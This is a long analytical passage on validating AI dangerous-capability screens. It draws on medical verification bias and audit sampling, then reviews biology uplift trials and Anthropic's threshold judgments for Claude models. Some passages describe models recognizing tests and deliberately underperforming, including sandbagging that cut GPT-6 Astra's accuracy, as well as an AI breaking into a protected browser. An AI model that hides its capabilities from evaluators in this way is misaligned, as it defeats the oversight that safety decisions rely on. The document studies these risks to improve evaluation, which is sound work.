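Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Begg and Greenes' method scales up the biopsy results to everyone with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One-eighth of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 among all 400 with normal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

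The correction depends on very few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found 2 cancers instead of 5, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and with none it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a cervical screening study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, and they calculate that a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

The method also assumes that nothing except the screening result influenced who got the better test. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues note in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011) that researchers cannot check this assumption from their own data. It would probably be false if an AI developer examined a few cleared models because an employee was worried about them. Those models would be more dangerous than the average cleared model, so extrapolating from them would overestimate how many dangerous models the screen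 misses. If the developer chose models that were convenient to test, the estimate could be too high or too low.

Checking cleared cases less thoroughly creates a different bias. De Groot and colleagues describe a study that tested whether doctors could rule out a broken elbow by asking patients to straighten the arm. Patients who couldn't were supposed to get an X-ray, and the others a phone call 7 to 10 days later. But 181 patients who could straighten their arm had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to correct the results, the chance that a patient who passed had no fracture fell below the study's 97% target. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it gave flagged models expert red-teaming, counted cleared models as safe because nobody had reported an incident, and treated the two findings as equivalent.

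### Sampling the cleared cases

The remedy is to choose some of the cleared cases by a fixed rule and give them the same in-depth assessment as the flagged ones. Statisticians had a general theory for such designs long before Begg and Greenes. *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (Neyman, 1952) reprints Jerzy Neyman's 1938 paper on a question about household surveys from Milton Friedman and Sidney Wilcox. Learning what a family spent on food took a trained interviewer a long time, while a related fact such as its income was much cheaper to collect.

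Neyman proposed collecting the cheap fact from a large random sample of families, grouping the families by that fact, and interviewing a random sample from every group. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) describes how epidemiologists now use this two-phase sampling when they can afford a laboratory test for only some of their patients. In an AI screen, the automated score corresponds to the cheap fact and the in-depth assessment to the interview. Unlike ordinary screening, two-phase sampling also selects some members of the low-scoring groups for in-depth assessment.

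Neyman also showed that two-phase sampling is not always more accurate than spending the whole budget on interviews. In one of his examples, an interview costs only four times as much as the cheap question, and two-phase sampling is almost 6% less accurate. When an interview costs 40 times as much as the cheap question and the budget buys the same number of interviews as before, the variance of the interviews-only estimate is more than 46% higher than that of two-phase sampling. The answer to the cheap question must also predict the interview result well. For AI developers, the difference in cost is easily large enough, but it is much less certain that benchmark scores predict the results of more expensive tests well enough.

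### How much an audit can find

In the example with 200 pairs, the screen clears 173, of which 2 are truly over the threshold. If the developers pick 20 of the 173 at random for in-depth assessment, the chance that the 20 include at least one of the 2 is

1 − (153 × 152) / (173 × 172) ≈ 22%

They would need to audit 51 pairs for an even chance of including at least one of the 2 the screen missed, and 118 for a 90% chance. An audit of 20 that finds nothing is therefore weak reassurance. Even if the screen had missed 10 pairs, the audit would include none of them 28% of the time.

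The audit also gives a poor estimate of the screen's sensitivity, because no result would put the estimate near the true figure of 80%. If the audit finds nothing, Begg and Greenes' method estimates the sensitivity at 100%. If it finds one dangerous pair, the method scales this up to almost 9 among the 173, and the estimate falls to about 47%.

They can improve their chances by sampling most heavily just below the cut-off, where a small error in the score can clear a dangerous model. Neyman's rule is roughly to sample each group in proportion to its size times how much its cases vary. Suppose the 40 highest-scoring cleared pairs each have a 4% chance of being over the threshold and the other 133 each have a 0.3% chance, which again makes about 2 misses in all. The rule then divides the 20 audits about equally between the two groups, so a quarter of the higher-scoring group get an in-depth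 assessment, compared with one in thirteen of the rest.

This division suits a developer that wants to estimate how many dangerous pairs its screen has missed. A developer that mainly wants to find those pairs might use all 20 audits on the top group. The next table gives the chance that the audits include at least one of the two missed pairs.

| Where the two missed pairs are | 20 from all 173 | 10 from the top 40, 10 from the rest | 20 from the top 40 |
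|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the top 40 | 22% | 44% | 76% |
| One in each group | 22% | 31% | 50% |
| Both in the rest | 22% | 15% | 0% |

When a screen misses a model because of ordinary measurement error, the model's score will usually be just below the cut-off. But a model could score far lower if its software tools broke during the test or it refused most of the questions, and audits limited to scores near the cut-off would miss it. A developer should therefore keep at least a few audits for low scores.

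Even a well-designed audit is an inefficient way to catch dangerous models. Twenty random audits would find 0.2 missed pairs on average, while twenty extra assessments under the lower cut-off would find 0.7. The main reason to audit is to learn whether the screen works, since every decision to skip an in-depth assessment relies on it.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

AI developers have far fewer cases than doctors. A company that released six models a year and screened each in four domains would need more than eight years to collect 200 pairs, and it would have replaced its screen several times by then. Developers could pool their results. If five of them had similar screens and each audited 20 of its own 173 cleared pairs, the chance that at least one audit included a missed pair would rise from 22% for one developer to 71% for all five.

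That figure again assumes independent errors, but AI models are much more alike than patients are. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so a benchmark that underrates one of them will probably underrate its successor too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of many models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they were more accurate models. This is only indirect evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities, but it matters for developers that use one model to grade another. Asking a second company's model to confirm the grade may not help much. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs in a small sample that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models share some of their confident mistakes.

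Errors in the two stages can also be correlated. The example assumed that in-depth assessment finds 95% of dangerous pairs, but it might find a much smaller share of those the screen missed, because whatever hid the ability from the screen could also hide it from the specialists. If it found only 40% of them, the chance that the 20 audits would expose a miss would drop from about 21% to 9%, and the developers would find the clean result reassuring.

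Medicine also has better reference tests, such as biopsies, which can usually settle whether a patient has cancer. But for early Lyme disease, researchers have to rely on a doctor's diagnosis, and the choice of reference greatly changes the measured detection rate. Horn and colleagues found that the standard procedure caught 69% of the 45 patients with laboratory-confirmed disease, compared with 29% of all 107 patients. However, 32 of those 45 counted as confirmed because they had tested positive on some version of the same procedure. AI developers are worse off, since *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Without a trusted reference, developers can measure how often the screen agrees with the in-depth assessment, but not how often either is right.

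The CDC keeps a panel of blood samples from patients at various stages of Lyme disease, from people with other conditions and from healthy people, and makers of new tests can try their products on it. AI developers could similarly keep old models that specialists have examined in depth, including some that an earlier screen had cleared, and run every new screen on them before relying on it. Stored models don't deteriorate, and developers can reassess them whenever elicitation improves. The panel would need regular additions, though, because a screen that works on last year's models may not work on stronger ones.

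Another difference from blood testing is that some AI models can change their behavior when they recognize a test, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A model that did this during a dangerous-capability screen might score far below the cut-off, where a developer would do the fewest audits. If it also recognized the in-depth assessment as a test, even auditing every cleared model would not expose it.

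## Laboratory trials compared with benchmark scores

In biology, researchers have started to check AI developers' low-cost benchmark screens against a better test. They measure what people achieve with an AI model and compare the result with the model's benchmark scores. The largest comparison so far is Active Site's laboratory trial with 153 novices, who gained much less from the models than experts had expected from the benchmark scores.

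### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial for which Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science. Random assignment gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet only. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus, using harmless materials. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

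Active Site chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI because they scored well on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on that test when they answered questions in their own specialties. The models ran without the usual filters for dangerous requests, and all participants had four hours of training in using AI before the trial began.

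The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI models did so, and five people without them.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
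| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |

The models may still have helped a little. The group with access to them did better on four of the five tasks, was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis estimates an 85.5% chance of some benefit on a typical task. They devised that analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The significant result for cell culture should also be treated with caution, because it leaves out people who stopped attending, and the models may have influenced who stayed.

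Completion rates were lower than almost everyone had expected. Active Site planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues cite forecasts from this survey of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The internet group also did much worse than predicted, so the forecasters had overestimated the novices as well as the models.

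With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely should have lowered their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40% after learning only that the difference was not significant. The trial is much stronger evidence against a very large effect, since both intervals in the table exclude a threefold increase in the success rate.

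### The same models on written tasks

Novices gained far more from similar models when they worked at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had a technical background and typically did one long coding task, either with or without the models. The available models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which Active Site's trial also used.

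The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, which is the figure to compare with the ratios from the laboratory. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models averaged 22.2%. The comparison with experts is not quite fair because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

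One exception was a long virology task, on which the group with models scored 53.4% and the group without them 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If they are right, much of the gain on the other tasks came from the models' help in finding information. But the result is hard to interpret because the participants' instructions mistakenly left out a required section.

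Anthropic's 2025 trial with Claude Opus 4 also tested written plans rather than laboratory work. It compared plans for acquiring biological weapons that people wrote with and without a model, and each group had 8 to 10 people. According to Gupta and colleagues, who compiled the results of earlier trials, plans written with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those written without a model, and plans written with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

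Chance can strongly affect results from groups this small. If the standard deviation of the scores was 60% of the average in each group, the 95% interval around 2.53 would run from about 1.5 to 4.4 with nine people per group. That would show some benefit on paper, but not that Opus 4 helped more than Sonnet 4.

### Newer trials

Gupta and colleagues' own trial at Amazon, published in July 2026, was much larger, with results from 527 participants across four domains, including 139 in biology. They counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale. The gain also had to appear both when people wrote plans with the model from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. The biology results did not meet this standard.

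The trial also shows that an intermediate measure can mislead. Specialists judged whether the model's instruction was as good as an expert's, and a domain was flagged if this was true in at least 10% of cases. The share was 69% for chemical weapons, 68% for radiological, 26% for nuclear and 19% for biological, so all four domains were flagged, including the three where the trial confirmed no material gain.

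Some of the three apparent false alarms may be real effects that the strict standard missed. In the chemical domain, the model improved the practical side of existing plans. Gupta and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study makes many comparisons. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that such corrections can hide real risks and recommends reporting results with and without them.

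The newest published trial is from November 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small test of whether its model Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3, which was already available. Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, using only their assigned model. The difference was not significant, and one outlier strongly affected the results. Reflection concludes that neither model offers material help to novices, but a comparison between two models cannot establish that, because both might have helped a great deal compared with the internet alone.

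| Trial | Participants | Work | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 per group | Written plans | Scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Benchmark problems | Accuracy of about 5% without models and 17% with them |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work | 6.6% finished without models and 5.2% with them |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 in biology | Written attack plans | No material gain |
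| Reflection | A small number | Written plans | No significant difference between two models |

The Amazon result complicates the idea that models help on paper but not at the bench, because its participants only wrote plans. The trials used different models, novices, time limits and scoring rules, any of which could explain the difference.

### Why written and physical results diverge

The most obvious explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and trial results is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which text conveys poorly, but this can't be the only explanation. Both groups in Active Site's trial did name YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. However, more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. The AI group had more trouble with molecular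 cloning, where the models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials. A good benchmark should catch factual errors like these, which don't involve manual skill.

Novices also have trouble getting the best out of a model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone scored 60.5% on LAB-Bench, while novices using models scored 42.2%. On a molecular biology test, the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%. Many participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answer.

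Copying a model's answer is riskier in a laboratory, where a wrong answer can waste days of work and a novice may not realize it is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

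People with some training might gain more from a model than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. A trial with novices can therefore understate the danger a model poses when more skilled people use it.

A benchmark also scores each question separately, but a laboratory project has many steps and can fail because of one bad one. If a model gives good advice 90% of the time and a project needs ten independent pieces of good advice, all ten will be right only 35% of the time. Active Site allowed unlimited attempts, so people could recover from mistakes, but many ran out of time.

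Some AI answers to benchmark tasks also work in the laboratory. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that every AI agent they tested beat the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks. In three experiments, they then ran code written by OpenAI's o4-mini on a laboratory robot, which produced the intended DNA. The novices in Active Site's trial could also use o4-mini, but here the task was well defined and a robot carried it out, so success did not depend on a user's laboratory skill or on knowing what to ask the model. The gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results may therefore shrink as automation spreads.

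Active Site also tested models that are now old. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. The trial is weak evidence about a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which came out a year after the last session. The laboratory conditions could also have biased the results in either direction. Participants had free equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, but a determined attacker might spend longer learning to use the models. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

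### Ruling danger in or out

Whether a benchmark is good enough depends on how a developer uses it. If the developer skips further testing when a model scores low, the benchmark must miss very few dangerous models. It must raise few false alarms if the developer concludes from a high score that a model is dangerous.

The trials give little support for treating high benchmark scores as proof that a model is dangerous. The models in Active Site's trial beat experts on written tests but did not detectably increase the number of novices who finished the core tasks. A developer relying on those scores would have overestimated how much the models helped in the laboratory. High scores can still justify precautions against a catastrophic harm.

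The case for ruling out danger is mostly theoretical. A model that knows much less about laboratory problems than a specialist probably cannot replace one. METR writes that companies could rely on this reasoning until models began to outperform experts in early 2025. Early trials are consistent with it. Gupta and colleagues list a RAND study with 15 teams and an OpenAI study of GPT-4 with 100 people, and neither found a significant benefit. But those participants also worked on paper, and the RAND study was too small to exclude a moderate effect.

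Nobody has checked the reasoning directly by putting a range of low-scoring models through a large laboratory trial. A low-scoring model might help in ways that a benchmark does not measure. In Active Site's trial, for example, the AI group was more likely to start the tasks, which a troubleshooting quiz would not predict.

So it is reasonable to give a model lower priority if it scores low and to examine it further if it scores high. In biology, this screening no longer saves much work, because the best models score high on most of the benchmarks.

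The AI researcher David Krueger seems to take the opposite view. In testimony to the Canadian House of Commons, which Zhang quotes in the taxonomy of threat actors, he argued that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A test does show danger when the model performs the dangerous act itself, as Astra did when it broke into a protected browser. But a virology quiz only tests knowledge that might contribute to a dangerous act, so even a perfect score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

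### How much a clean result can prove

Low scores have a further limit when the harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much an evaluator learns from a test in which nothing bad happens. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of all prompts, and the evaluator tries n independent prompts. The chance of seeing no harmful answers is

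(1 − p)ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100. The table gives the chance that a model gets a clean result despite producing harmful answers at the stated rate.

| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
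| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, we can say with 95% confidence that its harm rate is below about 1 in 174. The result is strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against 1 in 10,000. That may be good enough for insults or bad advice, but not for help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

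Kaur also works out how large a test must be to change a decision. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish an unacceptable harm rate p from an acceptable rate half as high. To cut the odds of the unacceptable rate by a factor of k, it needs a clean result on approximately

n = 2 ln(k) / p

prompts. A tenfold cut takes about 460 prompts if p is 1 in 100, and about 46,000 if p is 1 in 10,000. The factor k depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates seem equally likely at the start, the developer needs a hundredfold cut. At 1 in 10,000, this takes about 92,000 prompts.

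Real tests are weaker than these figures suggest because their prompts are not independent. Test writers often write many variations of one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between answers to prompts from the same template, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The prompts may also differ from what real attackers would ask, and adding more of the same kind would not correct for that.

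A skilled red team can do much better than a large benchmark. Kaur describes a testing campaign that would draw harmful answers from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to achieve the same reduction at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. To know which case applies, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

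These figures describe how often a model gives harmful answers, while a capability benchmark measures how much it knows. The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks if the dangerous knowledge is confined to a few topics. If only 1 in 1,000 possible questions would reveal it, a random set of 322 questions, the size of the Virology Capabilities Test, would miss it 72% of the time. Specialists can improve on this by choosing questions on the topics where they expect to find dangerous knowledge, provided they guess correctly.

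All these calculations assume that the model does not deliberately hold back when it recognizes a test. In OpenAI's 2026 experiment with GPT-6 Astra, instructions to underperform cut the model's accuracy by about 16 percentage points. On TroubleshootingBench, one of OpenAI's biology tests, a fall of that size would have taken Astra from 12 points above the indicative threshold to 4 points below it. Adding questions does not solve the problem, because a model that recognizes a test can hold back on all of them. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of doing so, a score below the threshold can never cut the odds of danger by more than a factor of ten, however many questions the test has. A positive control would not reveal the problem either if the control model did not hold back.

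### What a proper validation would need

Very few results pair benchmark scores with physical work. Gupta and colleagues list only three trials in which people worked in a laboratory, and two were pilots with 8 and 10 participants. One pilot found no evidence of a benefit, and the other found a trend in favor of the AI group. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models but has not reported results.

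Active Site's trial provides the only large comparison of laboratory results with benchmark scores. Participants could switch freely between models, so the trial produced a single estimate of how much the models helped as a group. It cannot show whether models with higher benchmark scores helped people more, which a developer needs to know before using scores to screen models.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that trials compare people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-only group would show whether a poor result came from the model or from the way people used it. The paper also recommends that trials have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase.

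The size of the effect that researchers want to detect determines how many people a trial needs. Starting from the 6.6% success rate in Active Site's internet group, they would need about 44 people per group to detect a fivefold increase with 95% probability. To detect a rise to 12%, they would need about 550 per group. Active Site's trial was large enough to detect a fivefold increase but far too small to detect a rise to 12%. Counting the steps that each person completed, as Hong and colleagues did, would provide more information from the same number of people.

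If a trial finds no significant effect, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends an equivalence test, which checks whether the evidence rules out effects above a limit set in advance. The interval for Active Site's main result ends at 2.62, so the result would pass with a limit of five but fail with a limit of two.

With results for enough models, researchers could fit a formula that uses several benchmark scores to predict how much a model helps people. Developers could then run the benchmarks on each new model and reserve human trials for occasional checks and worrying predictions. The trials would have to include weak models as well as strong ones, or they could not reveal dangerous models with low scores. Separating the contributions of different benchmarks would be difficult because, as METR notes, many of their scores rise and fall together.

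Even a successful laboratory trial uses harmless tasks in place of the dangerous ones. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes checking such substitutes by testing whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar tasks. In its example, a formula passes if it explains more than 25% of the variation in new data. That standard would be useful for research but lenient for screening, since it could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

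Benchmarks are hardest to validate when they are used to rule danger out. To show with 95% confidence that a benchmark misses fewer than 5% of dangerous models, researchers would need to test it on 59 models known to be dangerous, and it would have to flag every one. Developers could build some of these as positive controls, but variants of one model would probably share the same weaknesses and so provide much less evidence than the same number of independent models.

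## Judging how far Claude models are from biological-weapons thresholds

Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons describe what people could do with a model's help, which no benchmark measures directly. To judge how far a model is from a threshold, the company combines test scores, expert opinions and comparisons with earlier models. In May 2025, Anthropic could not tell from this evidence whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it applied stronger safeguards without deciding either way.

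### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

The line was the lower of two thresholds. It covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons. Anthropic now calls it CB-1 and applies it only to chemical and biological weapons, but in 2025 it also covered radiological and nuclear ones.

Anthropic's policy at the time required staff to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, even if people found better ways to prompt or fine-tune it in the following months. If they could not show this, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. A footnote allowed for cases like Opus 4, where a model was not demonstrably close to the threshold but Anthropic could not rule out the risk.

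The policy set no test score that would decide the question. Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog that it dropped fixed tests in 2024 because they might miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

Under a rule like this, weak evidence leads to more protection, which gives the developer a reason to improve its tests. The news site gentic.news argues that Anthropic's later decisions have the opposite bias, because gaps in measurement favor the verdict "not crossed". That bias arises whenever a developer adds safeguards only after establishing that a model is dangerous.

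After Anthropic took its precaution with Opus 4, the policy still required a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model was far enough below the next threshold. That became the difficult question. Anthropic treated later models as reaching CB-1 by default. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that it would need compelling evidence to treat the model as below CB-1, because Mythos 5 is stronger than models for which it had not ruled out the threshold.

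### What the higher threshold requires

A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A well-resourced team using such a model could carry out the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it, without recruiting the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need.

| Term | Anthropic's explanation |
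|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
| Well-resourced team | For example, one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programs |
| Small number of specialists | For example, hundreds in the world |
| "Otherwise" | For example, if the team had only the best AI models of 2023 |

The fixed date in the last row stops small improvements from adding up unnoticed. Anthropic's old retesting rule did the same by comparing each model with the last one fully assessed.

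A direct test would give some teams the model and others a leading specialist, then see whether both could produce a weapon. Anthropic instead tests parts of the process or uses harmless tasks that require similar skills.

"Substitute" also sets a higher bar than "help". The corresponding threshold in the 2025 policy covered models that could substantially improve the weapons programs of moderately resourced states, including by "substantially accelerating existing processes". Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of developing a novel biological weapon. That comes close to the 2025 threshold, although that threshold was about state programs. It falls short of the 2026 threshold because a team that works faster with a model may still need the specialist.

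Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised the novel-weapons threshold again on 26 May, two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 card. It said it wanted to track the danger more closely. It is sensible to watch for models that can substitute for experts, since a shortage of experts may be what protects the world from such weapons. But a model that only accelerates experts could still raise the risk considerably. Readers who see "below the threshold" in two different years also have to check that the threshold is the same.

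### The evidence on Mythos 5

Anthropic released this model in June 2026 in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with filters on biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners without the relevant filters.

The most worrying result came from a planning exercise on a harmless problem, protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them plant-disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to write a strategy. Two of the generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

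Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, which is close to what CB-2 describes. But with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time even if the two groups were equally good. All six teams had the model, so the exercise cannot show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

Expert red-teamers called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. They also found that it favored complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. It often identified a scientific flaw in a request and carried out the request anyway.

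In an uplift trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The teams rated its help as moderate to high on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. A separate trial gave the model to seven PhD chemists and only the internet to three others. The chemists with the model did significantly better, but the model could not overcome some of the obstacles to attacks on the scale they planned.

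The automated tests also gave mixed results. On a test of designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5 passed a mark set at the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants, but its average did not pass a second mark set by the best of them. In another test, models had to predict whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble. Mythos 5 passed, as had every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was impressed that Mythos 5 stayed accurate when given potentially misleading training data, which had made earlier models less accurate.

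Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was close to the CB-2 threshold but below it, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In its view, two weaknesses kept the model below the threshold: it rarely produced ideas that reviewers found truly new, and its strategic judgment was poor. For example, it missed how errors build up over a long program. Anthropic added that AI performs worse in real work than on tidy tests, which fits the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, and that getting the best science out of a model still takes expertise.

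These reasons are plausible, but they do not fully settle whether the model meets the CB-2 definition. The definition depends on what a team could do with the model, and the team may include recent PhDs. If those people can spot the model's bad ideas and supply the missing judgment, its weaknesses matter less. The generalists in the rice exercise seem to have done this, at least on paper. Anthropic's best counterargument is that a real weapons program has to work physically, and the company could not check whether the model's biological designs would.

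### Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic was less hesitant to place the next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, below CB-2, and described its gains over Mythos 5 as modest. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 on the 0–4 uplift scale, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert gave it a 4, the score for help at the level of a world-leading expert. Those who had tested both models rated it equal to or lower than Mythos 5.

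When the rice exercise was repeated with five teams, the results were slightly different. The two specialist teams scored marginally higher overall than the three generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell specialist submissions from generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. In a new exercise, Anthropic's STEM fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

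Red-teamers found two more weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misrepresented what a real paper had found. It also wrote laboratory plans that ignored limits on space or staff. A growing list of weaknesses is useful evidence, but human specialists have weaknesses too, so Anthropic could keep adding to the list and never conclude that a model had reached the threshold. Its judgment would be more convincing if it explained in advance which weaknesses a model would have to lose before it counted as a substitute.

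The red-teamers used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without trained refusals, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version. Anthropic saw similar problems in the final model, but says the difference modestly reduces its confidence. If the earlier version was weaker, testing it would make the final model look further from the threshold than it is.

Most recently, in November 2026, Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the system card's results from two new planning exercises, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. A team of phage experts wrote the best report, and no report so far had scored above 3 out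 of 10 for feasibility. The model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

Graders estimated that the submissions made with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for those made with Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate for Mythos 5 was 72.5 days, but that came from a different exercise, the rice problem. Mythos 5.2 is presumably more than a fifth as useful as Mythos 5, so the figures mostly show that results from different exercises do not form a trend.

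Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what kind of higher number would have crossed the threshold. He expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' typical failures, and he doubts that Anthropic's method would detect this in advance. His worry has some merit, because Anthropic put Mythos 5 near the threshold and has since reported improvements in two successors. Either those models are even closer, or the improvements did not affect the abilities that matter. Anthropic gave the second explanation for Mythos 5.1, based mainly on the red-teamers' descriptions.

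### An outside review of the 5.1 decision

Outside reviewers examined the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model probably had not reached CB-2. But they thought this level of evaluation would probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

One objection was that the decision depended on the subjective judgments of very few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons, and they disagreed sharply, so replacing one of them could have changed the overall impression. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts.

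Careful human evaluation is slow, even with more experts. The reviewers expect it to become impractical as models improve faster, especially if companies start using powerful models internally long before release. They therefore called for new automated tests aimed at the main obstacles to causing catastrophic harm. As far as they knew, Anthropic had introduced no such tests for novel weapons since late May.

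The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test understated what Mythos 5.1 could do. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to raise the model's limit, show how its score changes with more computing power, or explain why the current limit is enough.

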